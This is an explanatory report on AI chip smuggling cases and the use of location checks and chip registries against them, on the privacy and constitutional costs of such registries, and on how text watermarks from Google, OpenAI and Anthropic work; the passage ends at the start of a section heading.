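In May 2025 Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes (*The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, 2026). On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he had publicly acknowledged that smugglers had taken Nvidia chips into China.

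Huang still maintains that Nvidia followed the rules and cannot control how its chips move through the supply chain. The law partly supports him, since IAPS explains that Nvidia and server builders are not responsible for what happens after a distributor resells their chips unless they know the reseller intends to divert them. But a seller who sees warning signs must ask questions and may not deliberately avoid finding out. The argument is now about how much smuggling there is and who should have noticed it.

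### The cases, and what would have caught them

The largest prosecution concerns servers built by Super Micro. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of the servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use, and that a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went there in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

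When Super Micro's compliance staff audited the buyer in August 2025, the conspirators allegedly showed them some of the thousands of dummy servers they had prepared. They later set out some of these dummies for a Commerce Department inspection, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. According to IAPS, one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

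The Information reported the same trick in December 2024, eight months before the August audit. According to its report, which Allen cites in written testimony to the House science committee, smugglers copied serial numbers onto other servers when they heard an inspection was coming.

One of the accused, Ting-Wei Sun, has pleaded guilty (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and the company is not a defendant. On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a third current defendant, Shuwei Shao, and alleged that the group had also diverted servers for Megaspeed and its customers (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). They say Shao used front companies to hide who was ordering, and that one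 of Shao's firms develops parts for Chinese missiles and radar (The Korea Times, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*, 2026).

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Grunewald (2026) writes in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Nvidia found about 86,000 of them in a late-2025 audit. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips, but did not say how many it found there. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters that they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

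Huang testified that Nvidia became suspicious when Megaspeed refused to let Nvidia staff inspect servers still in their boxes, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

A smaller case shows the limits of a single on-site inspection. A broker known as William arranged a $120 million order for 2,400 H100s, large enough to require an inspection by Nvidia. Epoch AI nevertheless lists those chips as diverted.

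The table below assumes a rule requiring every chip to pass a location check at its approved site within 30 days of delivery and regularly after that.

| Case | Check most likely to expose it | Likely timing |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | Deadline for the first reply | About a month after the first diverted delivery; by mid-June 2025 for the April and May shipments |
| Super Micro, if nobody enforced the deadline | Inspectors switch on the servers and test the chips' keys | The August 2025 audit |
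| Megaspeed | Chip registry, plus inspectors' right to open boxes | The visit at which Megaspeed refused, by June 2025 |
| Gigabyte server found in Shanghai | Deadline for the first reply | Early 2026, many months before journalists found it |
| William's 2,400 chips | Repeated location checks | The first missed check after the inspection |

A registry alone would not have exposed the Super Micro scheme, because the conspirators would have filed the same false papers with BIS that they gave Super Micro. In the Megaspeed case, a registry would have provided a list of missing serial numbers instead of the vague term "substantially".

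The 30-day rule would also need a limit on storage, or a smuggler could claim the chips were in a warehouse waiting for a data centre to open. Inspectors would have to visit whenever a delivery was overdue and test the machines instead of just reading the stickers.

In the Super Micro case, asking the buyer before the sale where it planned to run the servers would have been simpler than tracking the chips and might have worked as well. Grunewald cites reports that the buyer was OBON, a Bangkok firm, and notes that its servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity. All of Thailand has a few hundred megawatts.

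Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had also secretly placed physical trackers in selected shipments of AI servers, sometimes in the packaging and sometimes inside the machines. These trackers work during transit, when a chip cannot respond to a location check, and can lead investigators to the people who receive the goods. But officials must already suspect a shipment before they place a tracker in it. Smugglers also know about the practice, and Reuters cited court papers in which one alleged smuggler told another to look for trackers.

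### Would smugglers give up?

It is easier to show that a check would have caught past smuggling schemes than to stop smugglers who know about it. They could try to extract the chips' secret keys, bribe an inspector, or run servers at the approved site for a few months before moving them. Whether they try depends on how profitable it would be.

Epoch AI's list includes an order of about 2,000 chips that cost roughly $50 million from the manufacturer and sold for $103 million, and another of 4,800 that cost $180 million and sold for $230 million. The gross margin was about $26,000 a chip on the first order and $10,000 on the second. A tracking system that added $1,000 a chip to a smuggler's costs would barely affect either deal. If it made smugglers lose every third shipment, deals like the second would lose money, but deals like the first would still be profitable.

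Whether tracking would succeed also depends on how much smuggling it is meant to stop. In 2023 CNAS hoped to hold smuggling to tens or hundreds of chips a year, well below what one AI laboratory needs. Reaching that level from Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 would require a cut of more than 99%, and no evidence on location checks supports expecting one that large. Halving smuggling is a more realistic hope, and would still keep about 140,000 chips a year out of China.

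Tracking could also help BIS use its staff better by showing which warehouses to inspect first. According to CNAS, just three reported smuggling cases brought in about $140 million in profits, far more than BIS's enforcement budget of $55 million. CSET reached a similar conclusion about the value of leads.

### Which kinds of misuse need many chips?

Smuggling matters mainly because of what the chips make possible, and harmful uses of AI require vastly different amounts of compute. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips for months. A chip registry, customer checks and reporting thresholds can all help a government find out who is training one, and then ask what the developer has done to test and secure it.

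Fraud needs almost nothing by comparison. A model performs roughly two operations per weight for each token, a word or piece of a word, that it processes. For a model with 70 billion weights, writing a million scam emails of 500 tokens each takes about

2 × 70 billion × 500 × 1 million = 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

One H100 running at 40% of its top speed could do this in two days. At a tenth of that pace, it would take just under three weeks. A 10²⁶ FLOP training run takes about 1.4 million times as much computation.

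The equipment can also be ordinary. Compressed to four bits per weight, the 70-billion-weight model takes up 35 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of two RTX 4090 gaming cards. Many image generators run on a single card. Someone who uses an open-weight image model to make sexual images of a classmate, or of children, therefore needs no chip that any serious proposal would register. A home computer can also adapt such a model using a few hundred pictures.

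Extending the registry to gaming cards would not help much, because millions of people own them for other reasons and being listed as an owner gives the police no reason to suspect someone. Many criminals use a commercial service instead of running their own models, and its operator can see their account and requests and can close the account.

A group running thousands of AI agents to break into computer networks might need a sizeable cluster and would probably rent one, so checks on customers could expose the group. These checks would help less against hazardous biology models that need little compute.

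Registration could still reduce small-scale misuse indirectly, if a government used it to find large developers and made them add safeguards before releasing a model. But once somebody publishes or steals the model's weights, other people can remove many of the safeguards.

### Will tracking matter less as AI gets cheaper?

Critics argue that chip controls become less effective as developers learn to get the same results with less computing power. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two. The estimate covers the cost of running models, not training them, and reflects lower prices as well as better software and chips. The decline is strong evidence against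 trying to control everyday misuse through hardware.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace continued for three years, a result that once took 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 4.4 × 10²⁴. About 900 chips could then do what had needed 20,000, and a fixed threshold would miss them.

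But Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that falling costs also help the developers with the most chips, who can use each improvement to build something better. They expect the largest spenders to reach new abilities first, including dangerous ones, and others to follow as costs fall. If they are right, tracking lets governments see a new ability early and gives them some time to prepare defences, but it cannot keep that ability scarce for long.

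The largest sites are also hard to hide. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days would take nearly 300,000 H100s at 40% of their top speed, drawing over 350 megawatts before cooling. Newer chips would need less power, but leading developers have generally used efficiency gains to train larger models. A data center that large needs power lines, permits and hundreds of builders. Governments hardly need a chip registry to know that it exists, but they may need one to know how many chips it holds and who owns them.

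Scher and Thiergart argued that training spread over many sites is a reason to track chips instead of searching for buildings. A 20,000-chip cluster divided among 20 sites would draw a little over one megawatt at each, about as much as an ordinary small data centre. A registry would still show one company holding 20,000 chips, unless the company had bought them through front companies.

No chip registry can detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one and so gets some of its abilities without repeating all the work. Reuters reported in November 2026, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, that one US official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The company whose model is being copied has a better chance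 of detecting it, because it can look for accounts that send suspiciously large numbers of questions.

Rented access abroad is now the most important gap. Megaspeed rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Grunewald says such rentals are generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, and estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. At the Huang hearing, committee chairman Tim Scott complained of Chinese developers using chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

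All of those chips could pass a location check, and so could chips inside the United States, where CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* found two Nvidia customers with Chinese owners. If location checks worked well, some Chinese companies would probably stop buying smuggled chips and rent chips from cloud companies instead. The US government would still benefit, because cloud companies can cut customers off, but it would benefit much less if nobody checked who the customers were.

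Chinese-made chips limit what any of this can achieve. CNAS found that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 had been trained on Chinese chips, which suggests that developers strongly preferred American ones. The count is old and covers only models whose developers disclosed their hardware. Even on Epoch AI's estimate, about two-thirds of China's compute at the end of 2025 came from legal imports or domestic production. Stopping all smuggling would not have reduced that supply, and tighter controls give Chinese buyers another reason to support Huawei.

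### How confident can anyone be?

No government has yet required location checks on a large number of exported chips. Such a rule would very likely produce useful leads, since in several known smuggling schemes the chips could not have responded to a check from their declared locations. It would probably also raise smugglers' costs. Any estimate of how much smuggling it would prevent is a guess, and a precise percentage would only reflect the assumptions of a model.

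It might be hard to tell whether a tracking programme had reduced smuggling. If it halved Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of 280,000 smuggled chips, the new figure would still be well within the original estimate's uncertainty range. Counting alerts would not resolve the uncertainty, because the count could rise if smuggling grew or if detection improved.

The Commerce Department could learn more by having a few hundred chips go missing without telling the people who run the checks, then counting how many they noticed and how long it took. It could also track the price of AI chips in China, which should rise if smuggled chips become scarcer. In September 2024 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States.

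## What would chip registration cost in privacy and freedom?

A chip registry would burden many lawful owners, who would have to report their chips and, in some versions, their customers. Most of these owners are companies, so the registry would at first hold little information about private individuals. Civil-liberties objections are mainly about how the registry could grow and what a later government might do with it.

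### Owners at home and in small laboratories

Registration would create an official record of people for something they legally own. The Chip Security Act leaves out gaming cards, and CNAS proposes no inspections for purchases of eight chips or fewer, so almost nobody with a home computer would be on file at first. A university laboratory might be on file, because one modern server can exceed the 16-H100 limit in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted.

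A limit set at a fixed amount of computing power would eventually apply to home computers. Nvidia's published 16-bit speed for the RTX 4090 is about a sixth of the H100's, so 16 H100s equal about 96 of these gaming cards. If gaming cards doubled in speed every two and a half years from the 4090's release in 2022, a home-built machine with eight cards would reach the limit around 2031, and a single card would reach it around 2039. Legislators could raise the limit as chips improve, but better algorithms also let developers do more with the same hardware, which is a reason to lower it. Hobbyists therefore have no guarantee that the limit would rise.

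Lists of lawful owners can also leak. In June 2022 the California Department of Justice accidentally published personal details, including home addresses, of about 192,000 people who had applied for permits to carry concealed guns. A leaked chip registry would help thieves find GPUs that are worth tens of thousands of dollars each and small enough to fit in a rucksack.

### People who rent chips

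Customers of cloud companies would give up more personal information than most chip owners. The checks Egan and Heim propose would include the home addresses and identity numbers of a customer's owners, but only for the very largest customers. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal had no such threshold for identity checks. It was aimed at foreign customers, but a company would have to ask all its customers to find out which are foreign.

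Usage records are also commercially sensitive. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund acknowledges that power readings could reveal when a company is training a model, but argues that operators already monitor the power and temperature of every GPU, so a rough location adds little. That is right about the amount of data, but customers could not refuse a legal duty as they can Nvidia's optional monitoring software, and a government can use the data to prosecute people.

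The records could also be kept after they stop being useful. US banks must keep customers' identity details for five years after an account closes. A similar rule for compute would keep former customers on file after the chips they rented had become obsolete.

### What the Fourth Amendment covers

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant to search. But under the third-party doctrine, people who voluntarily give information to a business usually cannot object when the government obtains it from that business. Two banking cases did much to define the doctrine's scope. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring banks to keep records and report large cash transactions. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), it held that customers have no constitutionally protected privacy interest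 in their bank's records of their accounts.

Chip sales and cloud bills are similar to bank records, so courts would probably uphold a duty to report them. Justice Lewis Powell joined the majority in *Shultz* but warned that a much broader reporting duty would raise difficult constitutional questions, because financial records can reveal a person's associations and beliefs. A rule covering every small cloud customer would be more vulnerable to that objection than one covering only companies that buy H100s.

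The Court has since limited the doctrine for phones. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that police conducted a search when they obtained seven days of a suspect's location records from a phone company. The law firm Wiley's *Every Phone Leaves a Trail* (2026) attributes the ruling to how much such records reveal, given the role of phones in modern life.

The Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating a robbery had obtained a warrant for Google's data on every phone within 150 metres of a credit union during one hour. They narrowed the list, and Google identified three users. A lower court had found no search, because Chatrie had voluntarily shared two hours of data with Google. The Supreme Court disagreed, six to three. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that phone users do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users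 do" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the majority left lower courts to decide whether the warrant was valid.

These rulings protect people's movements, which the location of a data-centre server does not reveal, so they are unlikely to prevent the government from collecting data-centre chip locations. A home computer would be different. In *United States v. Karo* (1984) the Court held that agents needed a warrant to monitor a radio beeper inside a private house. A gaming computer that answered hourly location checks would similarly reveal when somebody at home had it switched on.

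Companies also have some protection against searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the US Supreme Court struck down a rule that hotels show police their guest registers on demand, because hotel owners had no chance to challenge the demand first. A chip registry with random inspections would probably have to let owners challenge an inspection beforehand, unless they had agreed to inspections as a condition of an export licence.

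### Right-to-compute laws

Some state legislators want stronger protection than the federal courts offer. In 2025 Montana became the first state to pass a "right to compute" law. In *Groundbreaking 'Right to Compute' legislation signed into law*, written for the state's Senate Republicans, Schmauch summarizes the reasoning as "Computation is speech". Barkley and Chinault, of the Abundance Institute, say such laws let people develop and use AI without asking the government for a "permission slip".

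The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires government restrictions on privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. The test is demanding, but the Act lists some interests that count as compelling, including preventing fraud and protecting people from harmful deepfakes.

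The Act would do little to prevent a chip registry. It binds only state and local government and does not change federal law. It covers government actions that restrict the common or intended use of computing resources. Requiring a permit to operate a GPU would clearly qualify, but requiring owners to report their GPUs might not, because they could still use them freely. The Act is based on rights to property and free expression and does not mention privacy.

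A New Hampshire bill would have filled that last gap. Its text, in the New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB1124 (2026) Compare Changes* (2026), also cites the state's constitutional right to privacy. The House passed the bill in March 2026, but the Senate sent it for further study, and Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) records that it did not become law. The House had already rejected a constitutional amendment on the subject in January. Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* (2026) found similar bills in Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia, apparently based on a model from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group. A House committee approved Ohio's bill in June.

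Leslie Zellers of the Local Solutions Support Center, which opposes these bills, told Route Fifty that the right to compute ends where the government has legitimate reasons to regulate access to AI, such as protecting older people from scams. The bills' supporters also accept that some restrictions are justified, but the two sides disagree about how much proof a government should need before imposing them.

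### Buyers outside the United States

The Chip Security Act applies to exports, so most of its burden would fall on foreign buyers, who have the least legal protection. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not cover a search of a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. A data-centre owner in Malaysia would probably have no constitutional grounds to object to American tracking, and could not vote in American elections.

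Some of these demands already exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes licences for sales to China that require the buyer to identify and document downstream users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised remote access. The institute doubts that officials can verify compliance inside China, where shell companies can hide the real customer. The licences may therefore make honest buyers disclose their customers' names without stopping dishonest buyers from inventing names.

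China objected to tracking well before any law required it. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking features and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the chips also had no kill switches and should not have them.

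The regulator published no technical evidence, and China had a commercial motive because it wanted its companies to buy domestic chips. But a foreign buyer cannot easily check Nvidia's assurance. The chips accept only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so the buyer has to trust both what is in the chip today and what Nvidia may add in an update. Other governments are worried because the US government could pressure Nvidia.

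Supporters reply that tracking could benefit foreign buyers. In an IAPS study, Brass and Aarne argue that location checks could reduce the need for export bans on whole countries. A Malaysian company might prefer buying a tracked server to being refused a licence. The bargain would be more attractive if the bill required the US government to loosen its export controls in return.

The independent operator that CSET proposes might not reassure foreign governments, because BIS would certify it and they could still see it as under US control. Rival states would need a system that neither side controls. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes one that would combine verification hardware in each country's data centres with a separate data centre that both sides had checked. The shared centre would run privacy-preserving computations,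 so that each side could learn whether the other was complying without seeing its code or data. This would require new hardware and more cooperation than export enforcement requires.

### From locating a chip to disabling it

A timing check cannot disable a chip, and Transformer explains that it also does not reveal the chip's exact location or the data it is processing. But regulators may want to do more once they can find a chip.

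Brass and Aarne's study illustrates how this could happen. They write that the checks would not allow "any kind of invasive, unilateral monitoring". They also suggest that regulators could respond to a failed check with "region locking", which would stop a chip from working unless its location could be verified, much as some printers reject cartridges sold in another region. A milder version would slow the chip's connections to other chips until the owner explained the failure. Brass and Aarne see clear advantages in making locations as precise as possible, because finding a large cluster requires accuracy to within several kilometres, and they mention the privacy drawbacks in a footnote.

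O'Gara and colleagues discuss "offline licensing", under which a chip would need a valid licence to keep operating. They would reserve it for cases where AI's risks justified it or the chip's holder was less trusted. Foster's planned 2027 bill would bring a form of licensing to advanced GPUs much sooner. Region locking and licensing would do more than location checks to stop smugglers from using their chips. Both would also give whoever controls the system power over hospitals, newspapers and foreign governments that rely on the chips, and an attacker who stole the signing keys might gain the same power.

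A government could also put registry data to new uses. The US government promised Americans that their 1940 census answers would remain confidential, but Congress suspended that protection in 1942. The Census Bureau later gave the Treasury the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in Washington, DC. A legal promise made when data are collected may therefore not bind a later Congress. A list of chip owners is far less sensitive, though, and nothing suggests a comparable abuse.

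### The Clipper chip and Intel's serial number

According to AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, critics compare location checks to the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration proposed in 1993 for encrypting telephone calls. Two government agencies would each keep half of a copy of each chip's secret key. With legal authorisation, investigators could combine the halves and listen to a call.

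To make this possible, the chip added a block of data to each call that identified the chip and contained the call's encryption key in a protected form. The receiving chip checked the block with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories showed that a user could generate random blocks until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average. The government could not decrypt a call made with such a block. Clipper sold poorly, and the government had abandoned it by 1996.

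Clipper weakened the privacy of people who followed the rules but did not guarantee access to the calls of people who broke them. Chip tracking could have the same problem if smugglers extracted keys while honest owners kept reporting. The comparison is otherwise weak. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that Clipper was built to expose private conversations, whereas a timing check reads no customer data. Clipper's algorithm was also secret, while designers could publish a timing system for outside experts to test. The group's argument that tracking needs no new hardware is less reassuring, because it is easier to add functions to software than to hardware after a chip is sold.

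Intel's experience is a closer match for a registry. The Pentium III, released in February 1999, had a 96-bit serial number that software could read. Intel promoted it for secure online shopping and for companies keeping track of their computers. Privacy groups called for a boycott because websites could have used the number to recognise the same computer across the web. Within days Intel agreed to provide software that switched the number off by default. The German magazine *c't* then reported that a program could turn it back on without the user noticing. In April 2000 Intel said it would omit the number from its next generation of processors.

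The serial number threatened privacy because it identified a personal computer, even though it did not read files or report a location. That is a strong reason to keep home computers out of a chip registry. Intel's retreat also depended on millions of consumers being able to buy another brand, whereas buyers of data-centre GPUs have fewer alternatives.

Modern AI chips already have permanent identifiers, so the practical dispute is over who may read them. Even removing the stored key might not make a chip anonymous. Tee and Happel recognised GPUs from their physical quirks by running an ordinary program on rented machines. If fingerprinting works at scale, a customer who rented a chip once might be able to recognise it later, and the owner could not prevent this by erasing an identifier.

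### Which safeguards would survive a change of government?

| Safeguard | What it rests on | How a government could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Only a rough location | Partly physics, partly the number of landmarks | Add landmarks, or ask for the address |
| Proofs that only the owner can send | Technology the owner controls | Punish owners who stay silent |
| Exemption for small owners | Law | Lower the limit, or leave it fixed as chips get faster |
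| Independent operator | Contracts and certification | Change the terms, or demand the data |
| Ban on remote disabling | Law | Repeal it and require new firmware |
| Deletion dates | Law | Extend them, or copy the data first |

The most secure protection is that a timing check cannot read what a chip is computing. Even if the law changed, a government that wanted prompts or model weights would have to build a different system, because a signal's travel time reveals neither.

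Recording only a chip's rough location is a weaker privacy protection. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund estimates that timing can locate a chip to within about 50 miles, but Alpay and Alpay did better using a nearby measuring device, and a regulator could do the same by adding such devices. In a region with only one large data centre, 50 miles is enough to identify the building. A registry that records street addresses would make this protection largely irrelevant.

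Owner-initiated proofs prevent secret tracking, because the chip's reply has to pass through the owner's server and firewall. But the owner may have no real choice about replying if refusal leads to an investigation or a lost licence.

The remaining safeguards depend on law, though some laws of this kind have lasted. In 1986 Congress barred the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) from using its regulations to create a national gun registry. Dealers keep the sales records instead. When police find a gun at a crime scene, the ATF asks the manufacturer where it shipped the gun with that serial number, then follows the chain to the first retail buyer. The ban still stands, but dealers who close must send their records to the ATF, which now holds hundreds of millions of records and may not search them by name. Gun owners, who are numerous and well organised, defend the restriction,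 whereas owners of data-centre chips are fewer and depend on the government for export licences.

Chip tracing could work the same way. Gigabyte matched the serial numbers from Shanghai to its Malaysian customer within three days, without a government database. If later sellers had to keep similar records, BIS could trace a suspicious chip without holding a list of every owner. This would be slower than searching a central registry, and it would fail if one reseller lied or disappeared.

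Random inspections need a complete list, but the regulator need not hold it in readable form. The owner could write an entry for each chip with its serial number, its address and a secret random number. Software would turn each entry into an unreadable hash, then combine the hashes in pairs until only one remained. The owner would file that final hash and the number of chips. An inspector could then pick an entry at random, and the owner would reveal it along with the hashes needed to connect it to the filed one, which would number only 20 for about a million chips. If the owner had altered that entry after filing, the inspector would detect the change. The regulator would see only the entries it checked.

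This design, known as a Merkle tree, would offer stronger protection than a deletion date because a regulator cannot leak or repurpose a list it never received. It would not stop an owner from entering false information or leaving chips out, so inspectors would still have to visit and compare the total with manufacturers' sales figures. A later government could also order owners to hand over the full list, but it would have to do so openly, and owners could challenge the order in court.

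## How does a watermark in AI-written text work?

A teacher who wants to know whether AI wrote an essay needs evidence in the essay itself, which chip registration does not provide. A paragraph has only its words and punctuation in which to hide a watermark, whereas an image has millions of pixel values that software can alter without anyone noticing. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all hide their watermarks at points in the text where two or more words would work about equally well.

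### Tokens and sampling

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing from a vocabulary of 50,000 or more. Software handles each token as a number, and *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works* (Raschka, 2026) shows "The capital of Germany is" becoming 785, 6722, 315, 9856, 374. The model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities. Software then picks the next token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

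Practical Ecommerce relays an example from Google in which a model completes the sentence "my favorite tropical fruit is". The model gives mango a 50% chance, lychee 30%, papaya 15% and durian 5%. Normally a random number determines which word the model picks, and nobody records that number.

A watermark replaces that random number with one calculated from a secret key and the last few tokens. The result still looks random to a reader, but anyone with the key can repeat the calculation and check whether the words fit. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing a board game with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves are just as unpredictable to the players, but someone who knew pi could recognise the digits from a record of the game.

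### The green list

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the design that is easiest to follow. Before each new token, software uses the previous token to shuffle the vocabulary and split it into a green list and a red list. In the strictest version, the model may use only green tokens. A person who doesn't know the lists picks green about half the time, so the chance of writing 16 green tokens in a row is 1 in 65,536. But this version also prevents the model from writing "Obama" after "Barack" whenever "Obama" is on the red list.

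The softer version adds a fixed bonus, δ, to the logit of every green token. With δ = 2, the odds of a green token rise by a factor of about 7.4. If a green word and a red word are equally likely, the bonus raises the green word's chance from 50% to 88%. If a red word starts with a 99.9% chance, it still has a 99.3% chance afterward, so the bonus has little effect where only one word fits.

To test a passage, software rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. It needs the key but not the model or the original prompt. The score is

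z = (G − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where *G* is the number of green tokens, *T* is the total number of tokens and γ is the share of the vocabulary on each green list. The top line is the surplus of green tokens over what chance would produce, and the bottom line is the typical size of a chance fluctuation. For a passage with 130 green tokens out of 200, and γ = 0.5:

z = (130 − 100) ÷ √50 ≈ 4.2

Text written without the key would score this high about once in 90,000 passages by a bell-curve approximation, or about once in 75,000 by an exact count. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest treating a passage as watermarked when z is above 4, which corresponds to a false-positive rate of about 3 in 100,000.

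These probabilities assume that the lists for different preceding tokens are independent, as *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) states. Repeated text violates this assumption. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human-written article that repeats "Barack Obama" 40 times gets 40 green tokens from one random assignment. A well-designed detector therefore counts each repeated sequence only once.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested about 500 watermarked passages of 200 tokens each. On average, about 160 tokens were green, and 98.4% of the passages passed the threshold of 4. Most of the misses were in predictable text, typically where the model was repeating memorised text. The detector found all 375 passages with the freest wording.

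### Aaronson's scheme

The green list makes some words more likely than the model intended. In 2022 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed a way to avoid this. The key and the preceding tokens give each candidate token a number *u* between 0 and 1. If the model gives the token probability *p*, its score is *u* raised to the power 1/*p*, and the token with the highest score wins. With some invented values of *u*, the fruit example might go like this:

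| Token | Probability *p* | Keyed number *u* | Score *u*^(1/*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mango | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Lychee | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Papaya | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| Durian | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.0008 |

Lychee wins here. Papaya had a higher *u*, but the exponent penalises unlikely tokens, and it does so by exactly the right amount. The chance that a token scores below some value *x* is *x* to the power *p*. For mango, this means that the probability density of scoring exactly *x* is 0.5 × *x*^(−0.5). Mango wins with that score if the other three all score lower, which has probability

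*x*^0.3 × *x*^0.15 × *x*^0.05 = *x*^0.5

Multiplying the two cancels the powers of *x* and leaves 0.5, whatever *x* is. Mango therefore wins half the time, as it would without a watermark. The same argument works for the other fruits, because the probabilities always add to one.

The watermark changes the relationship between the words and the key. In text written without the key, *u* averages 0.5, but in watermarked text the average *u* of a winning token is 1/(1 + *p*), which is 0.67 for mango and 0.95 for durian. As *p* approaches 1, this average falls to 0.5, so a token that the model was certain to write provides no evidence of the watermark.

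The detector recalculates *u* for each token in the passage and adds up −ln(1 − *u*), which gives extra weight to values near 1. Unmarked text averages 1 per token, so 200 tokens should give a total of about 200, with a typical fluctuation of 14. A much higher total indicates a watermark.

Aaronson's scheme preserves the model's probabilities only on average, over many keys and contexts. Given the same key and the same run of preceding tokens, it always picks the same next token. Two people who ask the same question could therefore get identical answers, whereas ordinary sampling would vary them.

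### SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind published its own method, SynthID-Text, in *Nature* in 2024. SynthID-Text chooses each token through a knockout tournament. For every round, the software uses the key and the preceding tokens to assign each candidate a "g-value", which in the simplest case is 0 or 1. A two-round tournament needs four entrants, which the software draws at random according to the model's probabilities, so a likely token can enter more than once.

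1. Suppose the draw produces mango, papaya, mango and lychee.
2. In the first round, the g-values are 1 for mango, 0 for papaya and 1 for lychee. Mango beats papaya. The other mango ties with lychee, and a random choice sends lychee through.
3. In the second round, the g-values are 0 for mango and 1 for lychee. Lychee wins, and the model writes it.

The detector looks up the g-values of the tokens in the text. Lychee has a 1 for both rounds, whereas unmarked text should average 0.5. Each match favours the token with the higher g-value, but either token is equally likely to be favoured under a given key, so mango wins half the time over many keys.

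The fruit example also shows how strong the evidence is. Two random draws produce the same fruit 36.5% of the time, and then the match has no effect. When the fruits differ, the winner has a g-value of 1 three times in four. The average first-round g-value of the winner is therefore

0.365 × 0.5 + 0.635 × 0.75 ≈ 0.66

Later rounds add less evidence because the surviving entrants are more alike. Nine rounds would need 512 entrants for every token, so Google's software adjusts the probabilities directly instead of staging the matches. According to Google's developer documentation, *SynthID*, each calculation covers five tokens by default. Using more tokens makes the watermark easier to detect but also easier to break by editing the text. The detector can return "watermarked", "not watermarked" or "uncertain", and its operator sets the thresholds for these results.

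Google tested whether users would notice a watermark by giving some Gemini users a watermarked model and comparing how often people clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, reports that watermarked answers were rated as highly as the others across almost 20 million responses. In a separate controlled study, people who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality. The Gemini test is good evidence that the watermark doesn't bother ordinary users because it was so large. However, a thumbs-up is a crude measure of prose, and the test could miss a loss of style too slight for users to rate.

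### Why short or exact text is hard to mark

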